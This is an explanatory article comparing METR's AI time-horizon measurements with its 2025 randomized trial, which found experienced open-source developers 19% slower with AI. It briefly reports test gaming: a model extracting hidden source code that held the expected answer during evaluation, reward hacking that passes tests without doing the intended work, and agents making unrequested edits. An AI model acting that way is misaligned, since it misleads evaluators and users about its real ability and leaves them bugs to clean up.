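# Why AI task-length benchmarks and field productivity studies can disagree

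## What a time horizon measures and what a productivity trial measures

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do, in units of human working time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). A productivity trial compares how long people take to do their work when they are allowed to use AI and when they are not.

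METR published a study of each kind in 2025, both about software, and the results seemed to conflict. The first found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and that the horizons of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A few months later, METR reported a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks averaging about two hours. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, mostly models of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's generation. This slowdown seems surprising because a tool that can do an hour of skilled work unaided, even if only half the time, should shorten a two-hour job, and a developer who finds it useless can stop using it.

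The two numbers count different things, and the difference begins with how METR arrived at the 59 minutes.

### From timed tasks to a fitted curve

METR needs tasks that a program can grade. The original suite had 170 of them, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, using rules the solver must infer from examples. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulator run up to thirty times faster. Each task has an automatic check, such as a set of tests that the code must pass. With this algorithmic scoring, no person judges the quality of the work beyond what the check covers.

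Skilled people then attempt the tasks without AI while METR times them. Outside professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the longer tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. The human baseline for a task is the geometric mean of its successful times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would distort an ordinary average. METR estimated the time for 21 tasks that lacked a usable timing. For seven research-engineering problems, it fixed the length at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score that people reached in roughly that time.

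METR gives each model about eight tries at every task. The model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands and see the results. Each try counts as a success or a failure, and partial progress on the hardest problems usually counts as a failure.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to that fall, separately for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

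Here *t* is the human baseline time for the task, and *h* and β are estimated by the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 minutes to 20 changes the exponent by the same amount as going from four hours to eight.

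For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues gave a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five) of about 15 minutes. Those two points determine the slope, β = ln 4 / ln(59/15), which is very close to 1. With β at 1, the formula simplifies to *h* / (*h* + *t*). The predicted success rate is then 59/64, or 92%, on a five-minute task; 59/179, or about 33%, on a two-hour task, the average length in the developer trial; and 59/539, or 11%, on an eight-hour task.

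The benchmark implied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete the trial's typical task by itself roughly one time in three. That estimate assumes that a task that takes two hours for a contractor new to the code is as difficult as one that takes two hours for a developer who knows it well. The disagreement between the benchmark and the trial is therefore less puzzling, but a tool that succeeds a third of the time might still be expected to save some time.

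The smooth curve also hides differences between tasks of similar length, because a model with a 50% success rate may always succeed on some and always fail on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of running measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who could tell in advance which tasks belonged to which group would get far more from the model than the average suggests. Otherwise, they would waste time on tasks it always fails.

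The time a task takes humans also doesn't track its difficulty for AI evenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight line in log time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and about 30 minutes, and rises close to linearly elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

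### What the number does not mean

A two-hour time horizon means that a model can replace two hours of continuous human labour with a 50% chance of success. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that Thomas Kwa, co-lead author on the original paper, addressed first in a January 2026 note for METR on how people misread the measure. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Combining many small tasks also does not make a longer task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

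A model can't necessarily be trusted with every task shorter than its time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was only a quarter of its 50% horizon, and Kwa points out that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are serious or hard to spot. The existing task suite cannot measure a horizon at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

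The time horizon is also a rough estimate. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval was lopsided because the suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which lowered the top of the interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the lengths of the other 26.

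The growth rate of the models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results. The doubling time (the number of months in which the best models' horizon doubles) changed by less than 10% in every variant. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error confined to the long tasks would change the growth rate, and those tasks have the fewest human timings. The growth rate is therefore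 less certain for the newest models than for the older ones.

### The current figures

The seven-month doubling time is out of date. Kwa and colleagues estimated it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date for models from 2019 to early 2025. The fit gave a doubling time of 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249. They already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. After the release of Time Horizon 1.1, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that recent trends were steeper, with the horizon doubling about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and about every three months for models from 2025 alone.

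By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the task suite to measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* noted that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set. Grading also became harder. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, which they defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. If such runs count as successes, the horizon partly reflects how well a model can cheat the test, as well as how well it can do the work.

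*METR Time Horizons* combines the two recent trends and estimates that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.5 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month pace. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving fast at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. Comparing a current horizon with the 19% slowdown therefore means comparing models more than a year and a half apart, whereas the original puzzle concerns a horizon and a slowdown that both date from early 2025.

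### What a randomized trial estimates

A developer cannot fix the same bug for the first time twice, so nobody can observe how long the job would take both with AI and without it. Comparing the jobs on which developers chose to use AI with those on which they did not doesn't solve this problem, because they may use AI on the easy jobs, or only when they are stuck. In a randomized trial, chance determines whether the developer may use AI on each task. Over many tasks, the two groups contain a similar mix of easy and hard work, so a difference in average time reflects the permission to use AI, plus some random variation that the confidence interval expresses.

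This design randomly assigns whether developers may use AI on each task. A task stays in the AI group even if the developer was allowed to use AI and never did. The estimate therefore partly reflects how well developers judge when to use AI. It is also an average for the specific people and work studied, with the tools available that month.

Researchers usually give the result as a change in completion time: the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. A plus sign means slower. The 2025 trial's +19% is a slowdown, and −18% would be a saving. The speedup factor turns the ratio over, dividing the time without AI by the time with it, so that

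speedup factor = 1 / (1 + change in completion time)

A change in time of +19% is a speedup factor of 1/1.19, or 0.84, and a change of −18% is a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.22. The two scales differ more as effects grow. For example, halving the time is a change of −50% but a speedup factor of 2.

The result also depends on whether a study averages percentage changes or times. Suppose AI cuts a one-hour task to half an hour and stretches a four-hour task to five hours. The average of the two percentage changes is −12.5%, which looks like a saving, but the total time rises 10%, from 5 hours to 5.5. Long tasks dominate a comparison of average times, as they dominate a working week.

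Some randomized trials compare one AI model with another instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), where uplift means the factor by which AI raises a person's output, reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active human time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speedup factor of 1.8, or about 45% less time. The pilot measured the gain from using a better model on a task the experimenters chose. It did not measure how either group would have compared with people working without AI on tasks of their own.

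A field study, which follows people doing their own work, must also define when a task is finished. In open-source software, the usual unit is the pull request, a code change that a developer proposes to the project's maintainers. The maintainers review it, often ask for corrections, and then either merge it into the project or reject it. A researcher can stop the clock when the code first runs, when the developer submits the pull request, or when the maintainers merge it. If AI produces a first version quickly but that version needs many corrections, stopping the clock early will show a time saving that the later corrections cancel out.

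### The two measures side by side

| | Time horizon | Productivity trial in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The model alone | A person, with or without permission to use AI |
| Which tasks | Self-contained tasks that a program can grade | Tasks from the person's own job |
| Who grades it | An automatic check with a fixed pass mark | The developer, and the maintainers who review the pull request |
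| What the clock measures | Skilled people doing the task without AI | The person's time on the task, including time spent instructing the AI and checking its output |
| What comes out | A task length at which the model succeeds half the time | A ratio between two average times |

A time horizon uses human time only to set the length of each task. No one supervises the model during its attempt or loses time when it fails. The trial measures only the developer's time. Kwa argues that converting a horizon into a speedup would require screen recordings or coding-tool logs showing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand when they use a model of a given horizon on a task of a given length. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because even if the model needs human help half as often, the remaining failures will probably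 be more complex and each will take more labour to fix.

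## The 2025 trial that found a 19% slowdown

METR's developer trial supplied some of the screen recordings that Kwa asks for, and it used randomization to estimate how permission to use AI changed working time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that 16 developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had reduced their working time by 20%.

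### How the trial worked

METR looked for regular contributors to large, established open-source projects through its professional networks, on Reddit, and by writing to active contributors on GitHub. Fifty-one developers filled in an interest survey, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 with a substantial record on their project and time to take part. Several dropped out early, and METR excluded the work of three people, one of them for widespread cheating.

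The results cover 16 developers, who had typically been software engineers for more than a decade. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language.

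Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split long jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on the task. The order matters because AI can change how people divide up their work. Earlier field studies had counted pull requests or lines of code, and both counts can rise when developers submit smaller pieces or wordier code without getting more done.

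One task came from stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function for splitting text into sentences was returning a separate sentence for every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. On the other tasks, they couldn't use generative AI but could use search engines. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI that can answer questions about a repository or act as an agent that searches and edits files and runs commands. METR also trained each developer on Cursor in a half-hour call. The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and did most of the work in February and March 2025.

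Developers separately reported the active time they spent before submitting a pull request and any further time getting it ready to merge after review. They did not count days spent waiting for a reviewer.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and critics of the trial have pointed out that hourly pay gives people no reason to hurry. Becker and colleagues had considered bonuses for finished tasks, but thought these would tempt developers to split up their work or lower their standards. Since the hourly rate was the same with and without AI, it would distort the comparison only if it slowed people down more in one condition than in the other, for example if they let an agent run while they did something else.

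### From a 34% gap to a 19% estimate

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but random assignment had put somewhat harder tasks in that group. Developers had forecast that the AI-allowed tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. A difference of that size can easily arise by chance, but it inflates the 34% figure.

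Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with a log-linear regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β measures how completion time differed when AI was allowed, for tasks with the same forecast, and e^β − 1 expresses that difference as a proportion. The estimate of β was about 0.17, a 19% increase in completion time. The forecast is a good control because it predicts actual times fairly well, and because developers made it before the coin flip, so permission to use AI could not have affected it.

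The difference in average forecasts accounts for most of the drop from 34% to 19%. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, a slowdown of 22%. The remaining drop probably comes from the logarithms, which give very long tasks less weight than a comparison of averages does. Converting β to a ratio of average times also assumes that the leftover variation is the same with and without AI. If AI made times less predictable as well as longer, total hours would increase by more than 19%.

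METR (2026), reporting on a follow-up trial, gives the original trial's 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. Becker and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty in other ways. Most gave similar intervals, but resampling developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider one, which matters because the lower limit of +2% is already close to zero.

They also repeated the estimate with different measurements and parts of the data:

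| Version of the estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Main regression | +19% |
| Ratio of average times, with no adjustment for difficulty | +34% |
| Leaving out 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | +20% |
| Two extreme assumptions about missing review times | +14% and +23% |
| Length of screen recordings in place of reported times | +25% |
| Reported times for those same recorded tasks | +24% |
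| Only developers who used comparable editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Only developers who did not fail to complete any assigned task | +21% |

All versions of the analysis show a slowdown, so the result does not depend on a single measurement choice. But they mostly reuse the same data, so if the sample of people or tasks happened to be unrepresentative, all of them would be affected.

### What developers and experts believed

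Before the coin flips, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. In an exit survey, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The economists expected a time saving of 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%. Both groups had a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accurate predictions.

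The developers made other kinds of forecasts reasonably well. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 on tasks where AI was allowed and 0.59 on tasks where it wasn't. They could also tell, to some extent, which tasks suited AI, since it did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the largest savings. But they overestimated its benefit overall, expecting it to help on tasks where it made no difference or slowed them down, and taking part in the trial barely changed their minds.

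The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the regression's log scale. The estimate is a little over two standard errors from zero effect and about five from the 20% saving the developers believed they had. Even if AI had made no difference, they would have overestimated its benefit by 20 percentage points.

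In an August 2025 note on how it presented the trial, METR said it had considered headlining the overestimate instead of the slowdown, because the evidence for the overestimate was stronger and it seemed more likely to hold in other settings. METR kept the slowdown in the headline because it trusted the measurement and because the result was in tension with its own work on time horizons.

In *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025), the computer scientist Ben Recht dismissed the trial's error bars as made up, but still concluded that expert developers predict task times poorly and that people are far too optimistic about AI's effect on productivity.

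*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on other coding assistants, also found that perceived productivity effects were more positive than objectively measured ones. This is weaker evidence than the trial's because the review compared results across studies with different measures, while the trial compared beliefs and times for the same people and tasks.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which participants underestimated their gain, putting it at about 35%, and attributes the difference to that trial's simpler, well-defined tasks. The two trials suggest that self-reports can be wrong in either direction, so subtracting a fixed 40 points from everyone's estimate would be a mistake.

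### Where the time went

Labellers reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the time developers spent on the tasks, and noted what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. After removing recordings with faults, cheating or large mismatches with the reported times, Becker and colleagues had 84 hours left, covering 74 tasks.

When developers could use AI, they spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent the difference prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose somewhat. One developer admitted to going on Twitter while the AI worked, though another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

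Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of developers' time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting for output took about 4%. Together, these shares are too small to explain the whole slowdown. If a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, the two activities take up about 15 minutes. Even if AI saved no coding time, the other 4 extra minutes would have to come from prompting, idling or slower work elsewhere. This estimate is rough because the labellers prioritized shorter recordings and developers often did not record small changes after review.

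The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Rejected suggestions can take a lot of time, because the developer may read, test and try to repair them before giving up. One developer wrote that he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he deleted the changes and did the work himself.

Accepted suggestions also needed work. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes. This review burden (the time people spend checking, correcting or rejecting AI output) was probably heavier than in many workplaces because these projects had strict standards for new code.

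### The likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence that six did not, and unclear or mixed evidence on the other ten. The trial was large enough to estimate one average effect, but comparisons between subgroups are much less certain, and the authors describe this part of their work as speculative.

Over-optimism, the first of the five, helps explain how a slowdown was possible. Developers could have stopped using the AI, but they thought it was saving them time.

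Familiarity with the code also seems to have mattered. During the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with each type of task and how much outside material they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on those that needed little outside material. AI could be very useful on unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

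A related cause was that developers relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place. Another described a line of code that looked unnecessary but kept the software compatible with older data. He knew why it had to stay, but found it hard to give the model enough background.

The other two likely causes are the size and complexity of the repositories and the AI's low reliability. Developers said the AI made unrequested edits elsewhere in the code, which they had to find and undo. The main evidence for low reliability is the low acceptance rate. In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix in these repositories on their own, but they left out things such as documentation and important tests.

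Some of the unclear explanations would change what the slowdown means. If developers used AI to do more on each task, the extra time might have produced better or more complete work. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code is not necessarily more useful code. Developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks also had a smaller slowdown than the others. If this explanation were right, their slowdown should have been larger.

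Developers may also have traded speed for ease. Some found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues doubt that people would keep using it only because they misjudged their speed. A tool that makes work less tiring could be worth having even if each task takes longer, but completion time doesn't measure that benefit.

Lower-quality pull requests were probably not a large factor. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when allowed AI and 9 minutes when not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quality of the pull requests also looked similar. The trial did not test more powerful ways of using the models. Cursor normally generated only a few thousand tokens (pieces of text) at a time, and running several attempts and choosing the best might have produced more reliable code.

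Becker and colleagues found evidence against four explanations for the slowdown: old models, an unfamiliar editor, unfinished tasks and the choice of statistical method. Their alternative time measures gave similar results. Developers rarely used AI when the rules forbade it; labellers found AI use in three of 54 such recordings. Developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the recordings where they were allowed to.

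### How well the result stands up to criticism

The trial included only 16 developers, and another group working on other projects might have had a different average. AI slowed down three quarters of the 16, so one or two extreme cases probably did not produce the average slowdown. But each developer completed only about 15 tasks, which makes the individual estimates very noisy.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, tried to estimate how different the results of similar trials could be, using figures for how much results vary between trials in medicine and economics. The estimated slowdown in METR's own trial fell by only one or two percentage points. The probability that AI causes a slowdown on average across similar trials was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. Assuming that results vary as much as they do between economics trials, the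 95% interval for the average effect ran from −55% to +193%.

That range is so wide largely because of the borrowed figures, which were needed because a single trial can't show how much results vary between trials. The reanalysis is still useful for showing that there is fairly good evidence that AI slowed down these developers on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that it slowed down experienced developers in general in early 2025.

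Recht objects to the design as well as the sample. Developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI, and one task can affect the next because people get tired or learn how to use a tool. These effects would violate the regression's assumption that the leftover variation in each task's time is independent of the other tasks and of the AI condition. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that if developers did the no-AI tasks first, when they had more energy, AI would look worse than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers did not see the developers' whole working day and could not rule it out.

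Recht also objects that the regression assumes the same proportional effect for everyone. This objection is less serious, because random assignment lets a regression estimate an average effect even when AI helps some people and hinders others. He asked METR to release the data so that others could check the analysis, and METR has since done so.

Many critics thought the developers had too little practice with the tools. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) suggested that the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve for AI-assisted programming is. Most participants had spent tens to hundreds of hours with language models, but only 44% had used Cursor before. The experts predicted large savings even though METR had told them that just 25% had used Cursor, a preliminary figure that turned out to be too low.

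The trial provides little evidence that a short learning period caused the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use.

The effect of AI on developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience is much less certain. The original analysis had only one such developer, who worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him brought the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether hundreds of hours of practice would turn the slowdown into a speedup.

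Quentin Anthony, one of the four participants who were faster with AI, took 38% less time on AI-allowed tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He thinks the problem is how developers approach language models, not a lack of skill. He says they call the models tools but "treat them more like a magic bullet". This fits the accounts of developers who kept prompting long after writing the code themselves would have been quicker. His own result is weaker evidence that a better approach saves 38%, because a gain that large from so few tasks is probably partly luck.

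The experiment may have encouraged developers to use AI too much. METR told them to use it only as much as they found helpful, but the developers knew what the trial was about, and several said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI unproductively. Becker and colleagues compared developers who said they had used AI normally with those who had been experimenting or using it as much as possible. Their paper describes the result inconsistently, reporting a greater slowdown among the heavier users in one place and a similar slowdown in both groups in another. Overuse may therefore have added an unknown amount to the 19% slowdown.

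Recruitment could have biased the result in the same direction through a selection effect, which occurs when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Anyone who joined had to give up AI on about half their tasks, so developers who gained most from it had the most reason to refuse. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he was unlikely to join another such study because of it. The trial has no data on people who never applied. In the follow-up trial, which began in August 2025, selection effects were serious enough that METR considered the results unreliable.

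The tasks were also an imperfect sample of the developers' work. Participants called them standard but somewhat small, and the trial left out design discussions and reviewing other people's code. Smaller, better-defined tasks should be easier for AI, which would make the slowdown more surprising. But they are also easier for an expert working without AI, so the choice of tasks could have made the measured slowdown larger or smaller.

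### What the trial does not cover

Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI failed to speed up most software developers in early 2025. Their participants were unusually familiar with unusually large and mature projects, and two of the five likely causes of the slowdown come directly from those conditions. They consider the result consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects, or for people working in code they do not know. The trial also provides no evidence about work outside software development.

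The trial also does not rule out that the models of the time could have saved these developers time. Better prompting, more computation per task, training on a particular repository or much more experience with the tools might have changed the result. The 19% is an average, and some participants were faster with AI.

METR also warned against applying the result to later models, and thought that more reliable or faster systems could speed up developers even in this setting. By February 2026, it believed developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had in early 2025, although its new data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

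## How a capable assistant can cost more time than it saves

METR's trial measured how permission to use AI changed developers' total working time. Thomas Kwa has proposed an "uplift equation" that splits the time for a single task into parts:

speedup factor = human time / (prompting + waiting + checking + failure rate × human time)

Human time is how long the person would take to write the code without AI. Prompting is the time the person spends explaining the task, and waiting is the time the AI takes to produce its output. Checking includes reading the output, deciding whether to accept it, and making minor corrections until it is as good as the person's own code. The failure rate is the share of attempts that the person rejects. After a rejection, the person does the whole task by hand, so a failed attempt takes the full human time plus the time already spent on prompting, waiting and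 checking.

AI saves time when the bottom of the fraction is smaller than human time. Moving the last term to the other side gives the break-even condition:

prompting + waiting + checking < (1 − failure rate) × human time

The person pays the costs on the left for every attempt, but avoids writing the code only when an attempt succeeds.

Consider a task that takes 60 minutes by hand. The other figures in this table are invented for illustration, with times in minutes:

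| | Prompting | Waiting | Checking | Redoing rejected work | Total | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow checking, 50% rejected | 8 | 5 | 28 | 30 | 71 | 0.85 |
| Quick checking, 50% rejected | 8 | 5 | 12 | 30 | 55 | 1.1 |
| Quick checking, 15% rejected | 8 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 34 | 1.8 |

The first two rows both match a model with a one-hour time horizon. The person loses 11 minutes if checking is slow and saves 5 if it is quick, so the time horizon alone does not determine whether the model saves time. The factor of 0.85 is close to the trial's 0.84, but the example does not reconstruct the trial, where developers spent a much smaller share of their time reviewing AI output.

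*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), the paper on OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from professional jobs, makes a similar calculation with measured times. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-4o produced its attempts 327 times faster than the experts worked, but graders preferred its work to the expert's only 12.5% of the time. An expert who tried GPT-4o once on each task, reviewed the result and redid the failures would work at 0.87 times their unaided speed. GPT-5 was slower to produce its attempts, but graders preferred them 39% of the time, which raises the expert's speed to 1.12 times. In this workflow, graders have to prefer a model's work about 28% of the time before it saves any time, because a review takes 27% as long as the task.

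These factors may be too low, because they count an attempt as a failure whenever the expert's version was better, even if the model's version was usable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) varied the time needed to repair a failed attempt from zero to that of a complete redo, and GPT-5's factor ranged from 1.12 to 3.56. However, the calculation leaves out the time spent writing the prompt, which would lower the factors.

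The same break-even condition applies to retries. Another attempt is worthwhile if producing and reviewing it takes less time than its chance of success multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. With unlimited retries, GPT-5's speedup factor rises from 1.12 to 1.39, while GPT-4o's falls from 0.87 to 0.46. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think later attempts would go better, because people improve their prompts and get faster at reviewing. But retrying wastes time on tasks that a model always fails.

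### Why reliability matters more than the 50% point

Checking an AI's work can take almost as long as doing the work. People who write an analysis themselves work out the reasoning as they go. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that people who check an AI's analysis must reconstruct that reasoning, compare each step with it, and decide whether any difference is harmless or an error. Prompting can also waste an expert's time. In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, METR's Joel Becker (2025) notes that an expert may already know the solution and only have to type it, in which case explaining the task to an AI is extra work.

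How much checking is sensible depends on how often the AI is wrong and what a missed error costs. Lijo models checking as a search in which an error that is present takes, on average, a fixed time to find. Checking is worthwhile when the share of outputs with an error exceeds

time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − time to repair a found one)

If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it, and 10 hours to deal with one that was missed, checking saves time only when the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above that level, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 20 minutes at an error rate of 50%, 12 minutes at 10%, and less than a minute at 1%. Improving a model from 90% to 99% reliability therefore saves more checking time than improving it from 50% to 90%.

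The person also needs evidence that the AI is reliable enough to leave unchecked. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, they would have to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. Becker suggests that developers may need AI to be right 95 to 99% of the time before they can accept its suggestions without careful checking, though METR has not measured this threshold.

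A model's 50% time horizon shows little about its performance at 95% or 99% reliability. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model is 95% reliable on tasks one nineteenth as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% reliable on tasks one ninety-ninth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that means tasks of about 3 minutes at 95% and 36 seconds at 99%. Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. With the same slope, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to about 85 minutes at 95% and 16 minutes at 99%. These are rough extrapolations, because METR fits only two parameters to each model's results and so cannot fit the high-reliability end of the curve separately from the middle.

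### Reading every line, trusting the output, or testing it

Kwa distinguishes three regimes, or ways of working with AI code, and the equation changes with each.

When people read every line, the equation applies unchanged, and the speedup is limited even if the AI never fails. For example, if the AI writes code three times as fast as the person, the speedup cannot exceed a factor of three.

If the AI is reliable enough, people can stop reading everything it writes and accept some extra bugs. The checking term then becomes the increase in the probability of a bug over human-written code, multiplied by the loss from a bug. That loss includes lost revenue and damage to other projects as well as repair time, so it can be larger than the effort of writing the original code. If a bug causes a loss equivalent to ten hours of work, skipping a 12-minute check saves time overall only if it raises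 the probability of a bug by less than two percentage points.

A study that stops the clock when the work is handed in leaves out the time spent fixing these bugs later. Lijo describes an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some advice on prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without AI, but their answers were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Dividing the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate gives about 47 minutes, so the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than that to fix.

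In the third regime, success is easy to verify, for instance because the project has thorough tests. People then have little to check, and the main remaining risk is reward hacking, in which the AI passes the tests without doing what the person wanted. The checking term becomes the probability of reward hacking multiplied by the time lost to the resulting bug. Prompting takes less time because the tests help specify the task, and waiting takes less time because several attempts can run in parallel.

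The next table applies the three regimes to the 60-minute task. The figures are again invented, and a bug costs 600 minutes:

| | Every line read | Output trusted | Success cheap to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Waiting | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Checking | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost of extra bugs | 0 | 6 (1% of 600) | 1.2 (0.2% of 600) |
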